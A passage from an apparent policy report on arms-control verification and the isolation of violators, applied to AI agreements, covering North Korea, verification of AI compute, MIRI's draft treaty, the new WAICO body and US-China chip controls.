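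Inspectors watched the frozen sites for eight years. North Korea made no plutonium there, and it never finished the larger reactors, which could have supplied material for dozens of bombs a year. But it secretly bought uranium-enrichment technology from A.Q. Khan's network. American intelligence discovered the purchases, which the inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to see. The consortium, meanwhile, fell years behind schedule on the power reactors.

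The bargain collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. The consortium stopped its oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals on its equipment and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993.

North Korea then extracted enough plutonium for about five bombs from fuel rods the inspectors had been guarding. Between 2006 and 2017 it tested six nuclear devices. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them until they covered most of the country's exports, but this did not stop the programme. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

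Outsiders can still see some of what North Korea does. Seismic stations recorded all six nuclear tests, and satellites show when a reactor is releasing steam. Enrichment is much harder to spot. In 2010 North Korean officials surprised visiting American scientists by showing them what appeared to be about 2,000 centrifuges in a hall at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched sites in the world. Estimates of the country's arsenal still differ by dozens of warheads.

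A UN panel of experts had reported on breaches of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Eleven governments set up a replacement that October, but neither Russia nor China takes part.

### What the other states lost when North Korea left

Comparing Syria directly with North Korea would overstate the value of membership, because a government that leaves a treaty is usually more determined to break it than one that stays. A fairer comparison is between North Korea before and after it left.

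| | What other states could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea under the freeze, 1994–2002 | Yongbyon, continuously; enrichment only through intelligence | Stop the oil and the power reactors |
| North Korea outside the NPT | Explosions, buildings and some trade; inspectors at Yongbyon only in 2007–2009 | Impose sanctions, threaten force or offer a new bargain |
| Syria in the convention, 2013–2024 | The declared stock; signs of hidden work in samples | Assign blame by majority vote, suspend rights, threaten force |

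Inspection helped most at the sites North Korea had agreed to open and made almost no difference elsewhere. The other states also had more to withhold before 2003, when North Korea still wanted the oil and the reactors. But they lost this leverage because the bargain collapsed, and North Korea's departure from the treaty followed from the same dispute.

Membership also helped when Russia used its veto. After the 2017 veto, other governments could give the OPCW the job of assigning blame. But no comparable body had authority over North Korea's weapons when Russia used its veto in 2024, so governments had to set one up among themselves.

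Both cases suggest that once a violator is outside an agreement, for whatever reason, other states see less of what it does and have fewer penalties available short of sanctions and force. Neither case is a clean test of isolation, because nobody expelled North Korea.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

A government that isn't cheating may still keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that access good enough to reveal cheating can also reveal secrets that make a country easier to attack. They think this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

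Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that tries to find out. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, and success is worth G more to the arming state than being caught. By keeping the agreement, the two states together save S, the cost of the arms race or war they would otherwise have. As in the compliance condition, δ is the weight on the future. An agreement without inspectors can hold if

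δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it could withdraw the reward after its partner cheated. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.1, τ must be at least 0.27. If satellites and spies would catch only one failed attempt in ten, the agreement needs inspectors.

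Inspectors may also learn where a state's air defences are. In the model, this improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war and reduces the two states' combined losses from fighting, so they have less to avoid by reaching an agreement. If the inspecting state would then do better by attacking, the other state will refuse access. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than a state can safely give.

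Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991. They attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him, not to any weapons he was hiding. He had some reason to worry, since American intelligence did use the inspection teams to eavesdrop on his security services. His obstruction looked like guilt and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iran has made a similar complaint about inspections since the strikes on its nuclear sites.

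Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The main agreement that succeeded covered large warships, which spies could monitor without inspectors. The overweight cruiser and aircraft carriers that Downs and colleagues described suggest that outsiders found it easier to count ships than to weigh them.

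Governments can change their minds about how much secrecy they need. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that Soviet leaders did so in the mid-1980s, which helped make intrusive inspections acceptable. Political upheaval may create opportunities for such changes. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a new book that uncertainty over a change of leader or social unrest can enable rivals to limit their weapons. Syria opened its suspected sites only after Assad had lost power.

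Hostility probably makes the conflict worse. Threats may push a state into an agreement, as they did with Syria, but also make it less willing to show inspectors everything once it has joined.

### How the conflict could feed on itself in AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each country would need records of how the other's data centres use their chips. Those records could also reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments or how often the country's computers fail.

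A government that fears such spying will hand over less data, and the gaps will leave doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records. Before handing over data, a government also has to consider what a rival's future software might find in it.

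Something similar happened with nuclear tests in 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Washington wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not calculations by seismologists. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what others have collected, kept and passed on. He doubts that this would end the cycle, and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile government. He also assumes that both governments want advance warning of each other's progress, which would not be true of a government that expected a small lead to become permanent.

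The argument is plausible, but no AI agreement has yet come close enough to fail in this way. The nuclear history is less bleak than Daley's account might suggest. In 1963 the governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance, and in the late 1980s they accepted inspections, despite the same fears and the same kind of opponents at home. Negotiators on AI could likewise start with the commitments that need the least access to verify, and could agree on how much doubt is acceptable before anyone makes a particular accusation.

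### What others could check about AI

Verifying an AI agreement involves two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what it claims, and that it has no large undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this, which could back one another up:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
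- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The methods that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Governments could evade the technical methods until engineers solve many problems.

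Counting chips is the simplest part. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and put up cameras to check that none leave. In principle, a chip could also report its location by answering messages from servers around the world, because the delay in its answer limits how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

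It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. The operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun random parts of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can confirm 7 million, the check works only if the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder method is to connect groups of chips with cables that are fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for training a large model.

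Both sides also have to trust the checking equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rivals could each supply part of a device, so that neither could exploit a hidden flaw alone. Inspectors could also take apart devices at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand of all devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one that had been tampered with.

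Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where the devices move around and armed forces guard them closely. Scher and Thiergart also think that most methods need years of research, though a simple version of a tamper-resistant monitoring device might take less than two. Until then, they argue, physical access can often make up for missing technology. That would mean more foreigners inside data centres, which Coe and Vaynman would expect governments to resist.

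Most of this needs the inspected state's consent.

| Question | Without the state's consent | With its consent | Readiness in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, power use, spies | Declarations and visits | Available |
| How many AI chips does the state have? | Sales records and tracking of the supply chain | Counting and cameras; remote location checks | Visits available; remote checks need more secure chips |
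| Is a training run what the state claims? | Very little | Logs, repeated work, data from network devices | Years of work for most methods |
| Did the state test the model it says it tested? | Almost nothing | Tests on secured chips | Simple versions close, but not secure against a state |
| Is there a secret project? | Spies and defectors | Interviews, protected whistleblowers, surprise inspections | Available, with uncertain results |

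From abroad, governments can estimate how much computing power a state could have, but they cannot tell what the state uses it for. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a training run gives off heat and uses electricity just as ordinary commercial computing does. A state outside an agreement could train a dangerous model in a building that foreign intelligence agencies have photographed, without those agencies knowing.

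The loss of access would therefore probably matter more for AI than it did with North Korea. But a state can consent to monitoring without joining a treaty. A government that wants foreign chips might admit inspectors as a condition of the sale, and if it rented computers abroad, others could watch its work there.

### MIRI's rules for states that stay out

The American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty to prevent this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone whose chips are equivalent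 to more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, except in rare cases. They could rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could cut off that access too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-member states, so that careless companies there could not undercut companies that follow the rules. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

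If one member suspected another of a violation, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A council could order a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could impose more monitoring, require the state to surrender chips or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions" against anyone inside or outside the agreement who was moving towards superintelligence. These include cyber attacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips first, and members could still attack it afterwards.

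Denying chips to outsiders might work better than denying nuclear supplies did with North Korea, which had its own uranium and built its own reactor. One Dutch company makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out. But this depends on China being a member. If the United States and its allies tried it alone, the most important outsider would be China, which already makes some AI chips of its own.

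The rules on breaches look weaker. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the forbidden threshold. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach it in about 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge a complaint. One such run would not produce superintelligence, since several existing models already exceed the threshold. Continuous monitoring might catch the run sooner, but a state could still make a good deal of progress while the members were corresponding about the complaint.

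The council would begin with only the United States and China, and surprise inspections would need its unanimous approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, unless a later version stopped governments from voting on their own cases. But a single member could launch a Protective Action without the council's permission, and the council would review it only afterwards, so a government that could not get inspectors into a suspicious site might decide to bomb it.

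Scher and colleagues recognise that Protective Actions could escalate. They argue that governments would use force in such a crisis whatever a treaty said, and that clear rules would deter reckless states and limit abuse. That is a fair defence of writing the rules down, but the attacks would still be dangerous. A state outside the agreement has made no promise not to retaliate, and North Korea, for example, could do so with nuclear weapons. The draft also bases the attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

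The precedents are discouraging too. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025, but acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it works. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for four years after the bombing, and they have been unable to return to Iran's damaged sites. Under the draft, an attack would normally end when the coalition confirmed that the danger was over, which would be very hard without inspectors on the ground.

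### Whether to keep a violator inside

Some critics believe that tolerating violators does more harm than losing them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the United States often keeps observing an agreement long after its adversaries have stopped. It argues that this may prolong the agreement but "betrays the integrity" of the agreement and can damage American security. If other members see a violator keep its seat and its benefits, they may conclude that the rules are optional.

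Egel and Vaynman reply that violations have seldom spread. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other countries to use chemical weapons, nor did North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty lead many to seek nuclear weapons. They also point out that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating earlier agreements.

The two examples can't settle whether a violator does more damage inside an agreement or outside it. One violator stayed and the other left, and neither led many other states to follow. Most countries didn't want these weapons anyway, so their restraint is weak evidence that the norm survived. The most worrying exception is Russia, which had protected Syria at the UN. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies this, and even if the accusation is true,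 Syria's example may not have influenced Russia.

Egel and Vaynman make a stronger case about what members learn from a flawed agreement. They note that Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty had worried American officials since at least 2010, yet flights under the treaty gave the United States important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. Governments could share such information with allies or use it in public without exposing their spies. The United States lost that source when it left the treaty.

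Members of an agreement can punish a violator without expelling it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no procedure for expulsion, but its members can take away a state's privileges while its duties continue, as they did with Syria. They can also decline to re-elect a state to the OPCW's council, as happened to Russia in 2023, though Russia remained bound by the convention and open to inspection. Such penalties avoid much of the damage that the critics fear, because the violator visibly loses something. The other members give up little, since they can still send inspectors.

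Such penalties are weak, and Assad appears to have ignored his. An AI agreement would need stronger ones that members could apply quickly and later lift. Daley proposes closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets. Members could also take away a violator's vote, cut its quota of rented computing and stop sharing test methods with it. They should still require it to admit inspectors and keep open the channel for warning of accidents.

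This works only if the honest members can safely continue, as they could during the Soviet biological programme. If they have stopped training larger AI models and another member secretly has not, that member's lead grows every month they wait. Members of a treaty capping AI training would therefore need to agree in advance how large a breach must be, and how long it must go uncorrected, before they are released from their own limits.

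## Whether isolation creates rival coalitions

A government that loses its vote, its market or its supply of chips can look for other partners, and several governments in that position may set up an organisation of their own. Opponents of isolation often warn of this. If they are right, punishing one violator makes the next agreement harder to enforce, because other states can join the rival coalition instead.

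### The steps of the claim

1. Some states shut another out of an agreement, a market or a forum, so it values its remaining partners more.
2. A stronger state, the patron, offers it trade, arms or recognition.
3. The excluded states organise.
4. Their organisation weakens the old rules, either by sheltering governments that break them or by writing laxer ones.

In the compliance condition, the first two steps raise p, the payoff to a state caught cheating, so deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection.

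The claim that isolation creates rival coalitions would be weakened if the founders had planned their organisation before anyone excluded them, if states that had not been excluded joined just as readily, or if most excluded states did not join a rival. Even when isolation produces a rival, the original coalition's members may keep following their rules, in which case the fourth step of the argument fails.

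A punished state may not need a coalition if foreign companies will trade with it for profit. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early studied American sanctions from the second half of the twentieth century and distinguished this kind of trade from help that governments give for political reasons, such as the cheap oil the Soviet Union supplied to Cuba. When American companies leave a market, the remaining sellers have less competition and can charge more. Early found that trade for profit does a lot to make sanctions fail, and that American allies often take part in it. Dubai, for example, became a major route for goods on their way to Iran, although the United Arab Emirates hosts American forces.

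Political patrons are less dependable than commercial suppliers because they have to keep paying. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after Soviet support ended. For AI, Early's evidence suggests that a punished state's best alternative may be a chip reseller in a country friendly to the United States. Avoiding a rival coalition would not stop those sales.

### ECOWAS and the Sahel states

The members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) agreed in 2001 not to tolerate governments that take power by unconstitutional means. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. ECOWAS suspended all three countries, but its other penalties differed widely.

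After Mali's rulers proposed delaying elections for several years, the other ECOWAS members closed their borders with Mali in January 2022, stopped most trade and froze its government's money at the regional central bank. They lifted these measures six months later, after Mali promised a vote by early 2024. Burkina Faso faced no comparable trade sanctions. Niger faced the harshest response. ECOWAS closed the borders, stopped financial transactions and threatened to use force unless Niger restored its elected president within a week. Nigeria also cut off its electricity exports to Niger.

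Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves. In September 2023 the three governments signed a mutual defence pact creating the Alliance of Sahel States. In January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the next month and asked all three to stay, but they formally left in January 2025.

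This sequence fits the first three steps well. Russia acted as patron, supplying fighters, trainers and arms. But Russian mercenaries had reached Mali in December 2021, before the heaviest sanctions. The three armies were also fighting the same jihadist groups around their shared borders, and their rulers resented French influence in the region and did not want anyone else to set an election date.

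Differences between the countries help to separate these causes. Burkina Faso joined the alliance without having suffered a trade embargo, so lost trade can't explain its choice. After Guinea's coup in 2021, ECOWAS suspended the country and imposed penalties on its rulers, but Guinea stayed in ECOWAS and didn't join the alliance. It had kept its border with Mali open in 2022, which gave Mali a route to the sea. The threat of invasion probably did more than the sanctions to bring the three members together, since they formed the alliance within weeks of the threat and made mutual defence its core.

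The damage to the rule against coups was partial. Niger's ruler took a five-year term in March 2025 and Mali's received one that July, both without an election. No regional body now presses them to set an election date. But Mali had already postponed its promised election in September 2023, while it was still a member. The remaining members still act against some coups. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025, Nigeria and other members sent forces to help the government. The three countries also kept the currency they share with five ECOWAS members, and ECOWAS went on letting their citizens travel and trade.

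### The two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. Countries that join the convention must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud and help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia belonged to the Council at the time and could have signed, but refused. It objected mainly to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if the person entitled to disclose it agrees.

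Russia circulated its own draft for a UN cybercrime treaty in 2017. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin negotiations, against the wishes of the United States and the European Union. Governments agreed on a text in August 2024, and more than sixty, including Britain but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

Since Russia had shut itself out, this case shows that a government can promote a rival simply because it dislikes the existing rules, not that isolation creates rivals. But a milder kind of exclusion did help Russia win votes. Countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, and most of them had no part in writing it. India long gave this as a reason for staying out.

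The new UN treaty has not obviously weakened the Budapest Convention, which grew from fewer than 60 members in 2017 to about 80 in 2025. Russia wanted the UN treaty to cover a long list of crimes. American and European negotiators had opposed the talks but took part anyway, and they obtained a shorter list and many provisions modelled on the Budapest Convention. Iran asked for a vote to remove human rights safeguards and lost heavily. Human rights groups still object that the treaty helps governments gather evidence about any offence that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. If Western governments had boycotted the talks, they would probably have faced a treaty much closer to Russia's draft.

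### WAICO's members and powers

The closest case in AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no government had announced it would join before 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed two weeks later. The table uses the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as Asian.

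| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and Southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
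| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Reports are inconsistent about when Iran signed. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* counts it among the 29 governments that signed on 16 July, a Thursday. But the same article reports that Iran's ambassador signed on a Friday, at a meeting with the Chinese official Liu Bin. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) dates that meeting to 31 July. Iran can still call itself a founder, because China now uses the word for every government that has signed. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 signatories by November.

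China became the first of the 38 to ratify the agreement when its legislature's standing committee approved it on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system. A council takes its decisions and a secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, any state can join, and the council can admit other states and international organisations as observers. WAICO has three main tasks:

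- training people and widening access to AI, especially in developing countries
- matching countries that want AI applications with suppliers
- supporting the UN's work on AI

The organisation is also meant to harmonise technical standards and make different countries' systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states.

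The agreement is about as general on safety as the summit declarations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC adds that members want to reduce risks and promote secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its account of the agreement mentions no threshold for dangerous systems, inspectors or penalties.

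### Whether isolation explains the membership

Most of WAICO's founders were not isolated. Six of the 29 have faced heavy Western sanctions in recent years: Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar and Nicaragua. China faces strict controls on the chips it can buy. The other 22 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia, which trade freely with the West.

Other governments had not kept WAICO's founders out of AI diplomacy either. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Kenya is also one of the ten members of the network of AI safety institutes, which China has never joined. At least four of the 29 founders (China, Russia, Cuba and Myanmar) endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, as did Iran. The most heavily sanctioned governments had therefore been welcome at a large summit five months before WAICO was founded.

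However, comparing the share of each group that joined is fairer than counting members, because far more states are free of sanctions than under them. Ten states have faced especially broad sanctions in recent years: Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Sudan. Eight of them had signed by the end of July. Excluding China, 28 of the other 182 UN members had signed, or about 15%. The choice of ten is debatable, but adding Afghanistan and the three Sahel states, none of which had signed by then, would lower the first group's share only to 8 in 14.

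So sanctioned states were much more likely to join, as the isolation explanation predicts, but most of them already had close ties with China. In Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the leaders of Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan declare that they will cooperate more closely on AI. All nine states later signed the WAICO agreement, although only three are among the ten heavily sanctioned states. India belongs to the same security group but was missing from the declaration and hasn't joined WAICO. Existing ties with Beijing therefore predict membership at least as well as sanctions do. The two causes are hard to separate, since sanctions have also pushed some of these states towards China.

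Isolation could also have pushed China to found WAICO. The United States began its broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which SESEC identifies as the origin of WAICO. Xi Jinping criticised such restrictions when he presented the organisation in July 2026. But China's exclusion from the institute network can't have prompted the project, because the network did not exist until 2024. China launched its initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had invited it.

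China's interest in writing the rules is also much older than the chip controls. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, points out that Beijing had been wary of American-led internet governance since the 1990s. For years it spread its influence mostly by selling networks and surveillance equipment, but it has recently put more effort into international norms and institutions. The chip controls probably gave Beijing another reason to pursue this interest.

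### Access, status and a vacant place

The simplest explanation for why most members joined is that China offered them something useful and asked for little in return. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office.

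These governments were mostly seeking benefits, and some dealt with both sides. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, only weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. It also notes that governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first in the consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI. Most other groups put safety first. An organisation that offers training will therefore attract many governments, whoever runs it and whatever they think of sanctions.

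Resentment at having no say also matters. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* observed that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries that the AI race has left behind. Asia Times suggested that countries used to following others' AI rules would think it worth accepting an invitation to help write them, even from Beijing. Much the same complaint contributed to the General Assembly vote on cybercrime.

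The United States also gave China an opportunity. AI Safety in China reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to impose central control on AI. In June 2026, the US government briefly stopped foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models. India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* took this as a sign that access to the best AI may come to depend on nationality. Governments that depended on American models therefore had good reason to want a second supplier.

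That episode is the best evidence that fear of future exclusion, rather than actual exclusion, drew some states towards WAICO. It can't have mattered much, though, since the restriction also applied to people from America's closest allies and none of them joined. India also worries about losing access to foreign technology, but it stayed out because it distrusts China more. It was the only founding member of the BRICS group of large emerging economies that didn't join.

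### Chinese and Western readings

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a public service. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as a response to the call of the Global South. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), he told the same Shanghai audience that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and argued that every nation needs a seat at the table.

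Many Western observers see WAICO as an attempt to build a separate order under Chinese leadership. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* took this view and noted that no Western country had signed. In May, before the signing, Basu expected China to use WAICO to agree on common positions and then promote them at the UN. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warned that WAICO could spread Chinese ideas without replacing any existing body, by training officials and bringing governments together until state control of information seemed normal.

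Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, was less alarmed. She thought WAICO looked mostly like a new framework for projects China was already running with individual countries. She expected Chinese norms to spread through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt, more than through documents.

The two readings describe different parts of the same policy, and a government can provide a public service to gain influence. WAICO's promises so far best fit Blablová's account. If all 5,000 training places went to members other than China, each of them would get about 27 a year, too few to win a government's loyalty, let alone make up for Western sanctions. Basu also doubted in May that developing countries would adopt China's state-centred view of technology wholesale, and their signatures two months later commit them to very little.

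### What a second organisation does to safety norms

WAICO could weaken safety norms in several ways. A government under pressure to test its models properly could point to an easier WAICO standard. Members could vote together at the UN against stricter rules. WAICO could also help a violator find replacements if other countries cut off its access to chips or computing power.

Governments have made almost no AI commitments specific enough to break, so a rival coalition would currently have little to weaken. China also remains in the forums it shares with the West. In September 2026 its ministers joined those of the United States, the EU and India in a G20 statement on new technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

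There is also a good precedent for using a second organisation to extend rules to states the first can't easily reach. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which runs the grey list, has a partner body called the Eurasian Group, founded in Moscow in 2004. Its members, which include Russia, Belarus, China and several Central Asian states, assess one another against the FATF's standards. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia stayed in the Eurasian Group and so remained bound to apply those standards.

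The Eurasian Group applies standards written by someone else, while WAICO can write its own, though it could also borrow existing ones. According to studies that Blablová mentions, some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than comparable Western ones, and these models are cheap and increasingly popular abroad. If WAICO persuaded their makers to test them more thoroughly, people in many countries would benefit. WAICO's members also include Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba, none of which belongs to the institute network. Xi has said that AI should stay under human control, so a WAICO rule on that subject would not require China to change its position.

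Western governments could test the suspicion that WAICO exists mainly to spread Chinese influence, and doing so would take little effort. Kenya, which belongs to both WAICO and the network, could propose that WAICO adopt the network's published guidance on evaluating models, or a shared definition of an AI incident. A Western government could ask for observer status, which would let it follow the work without endorsing it. If the council refused both requests, the suspicion would look much stronger. If Western governments boycott WAICO from the start, they lose the chance to shape it as they shaped the UN cybercrime treaty.

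The greater danger would come with a strict agreement, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. A state that wanted to escape the cap would need chips, electricity and engineers, which China could supply but WAICO's secretariat cannot. Anyone can already download the open models that Chinese companies publish, whether or not their government has joined WAICO. If China accepted the cap and enforced it on its own companies, WAICO membership would do little to help a state evade it. If China rejected the cap, it could supply violators even without WAICO.

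## The United States and China: chip controls alongside AI talks

China could supply a state that wanted to escape an AI agreement, but its own companies can't buy all the advanced chips they want. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their supply through export controls, which are rules that ban sales of certain goods to certain buyers or require a license for them, chiefly to deny those buyers a capability. Over the same period, American and Chinese officials have met several times to discuss the dangers of AI. The United States has therefore isolated China and engaged it at the same time, and the timing of the controls and the talks gives some evidence on whether one policy hinders the other.

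### Controls and talks since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues the chip controls. The table lists the bureau's main decisions alongside the main meetings between the US and Chinese governments.

| Date | Chip controls | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Tighter: licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter: limits extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | |
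| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree near San Francisco to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | | First official AI talks, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons, in Lima |
| 2 December 2024 | Tighter: fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | |
| January 2025 | Tighter: the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and new checks for chip factories | |
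| April 2025 | Tighter: licences for the H20, the best Nvidia chip still on sale in China | |
| May 2025 | Looser: Washington says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| July–August 2025 | Looser: Washington agrees to license the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | |
| 30 October 2025 | Looser: Washington agrees to suspend a rule that extended trade blacklists to subsidiaries | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce in South Korea |
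| December 2025–January 2026 | Looser: licences for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; a Board of Trade follows |
| 25–26 September 2026 | | Washington summit: an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 2–3 November 2026 | | Defence officials discuss crisis communication in Washington |
| 10 November 2026 | | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, describes plans for the dialogue |
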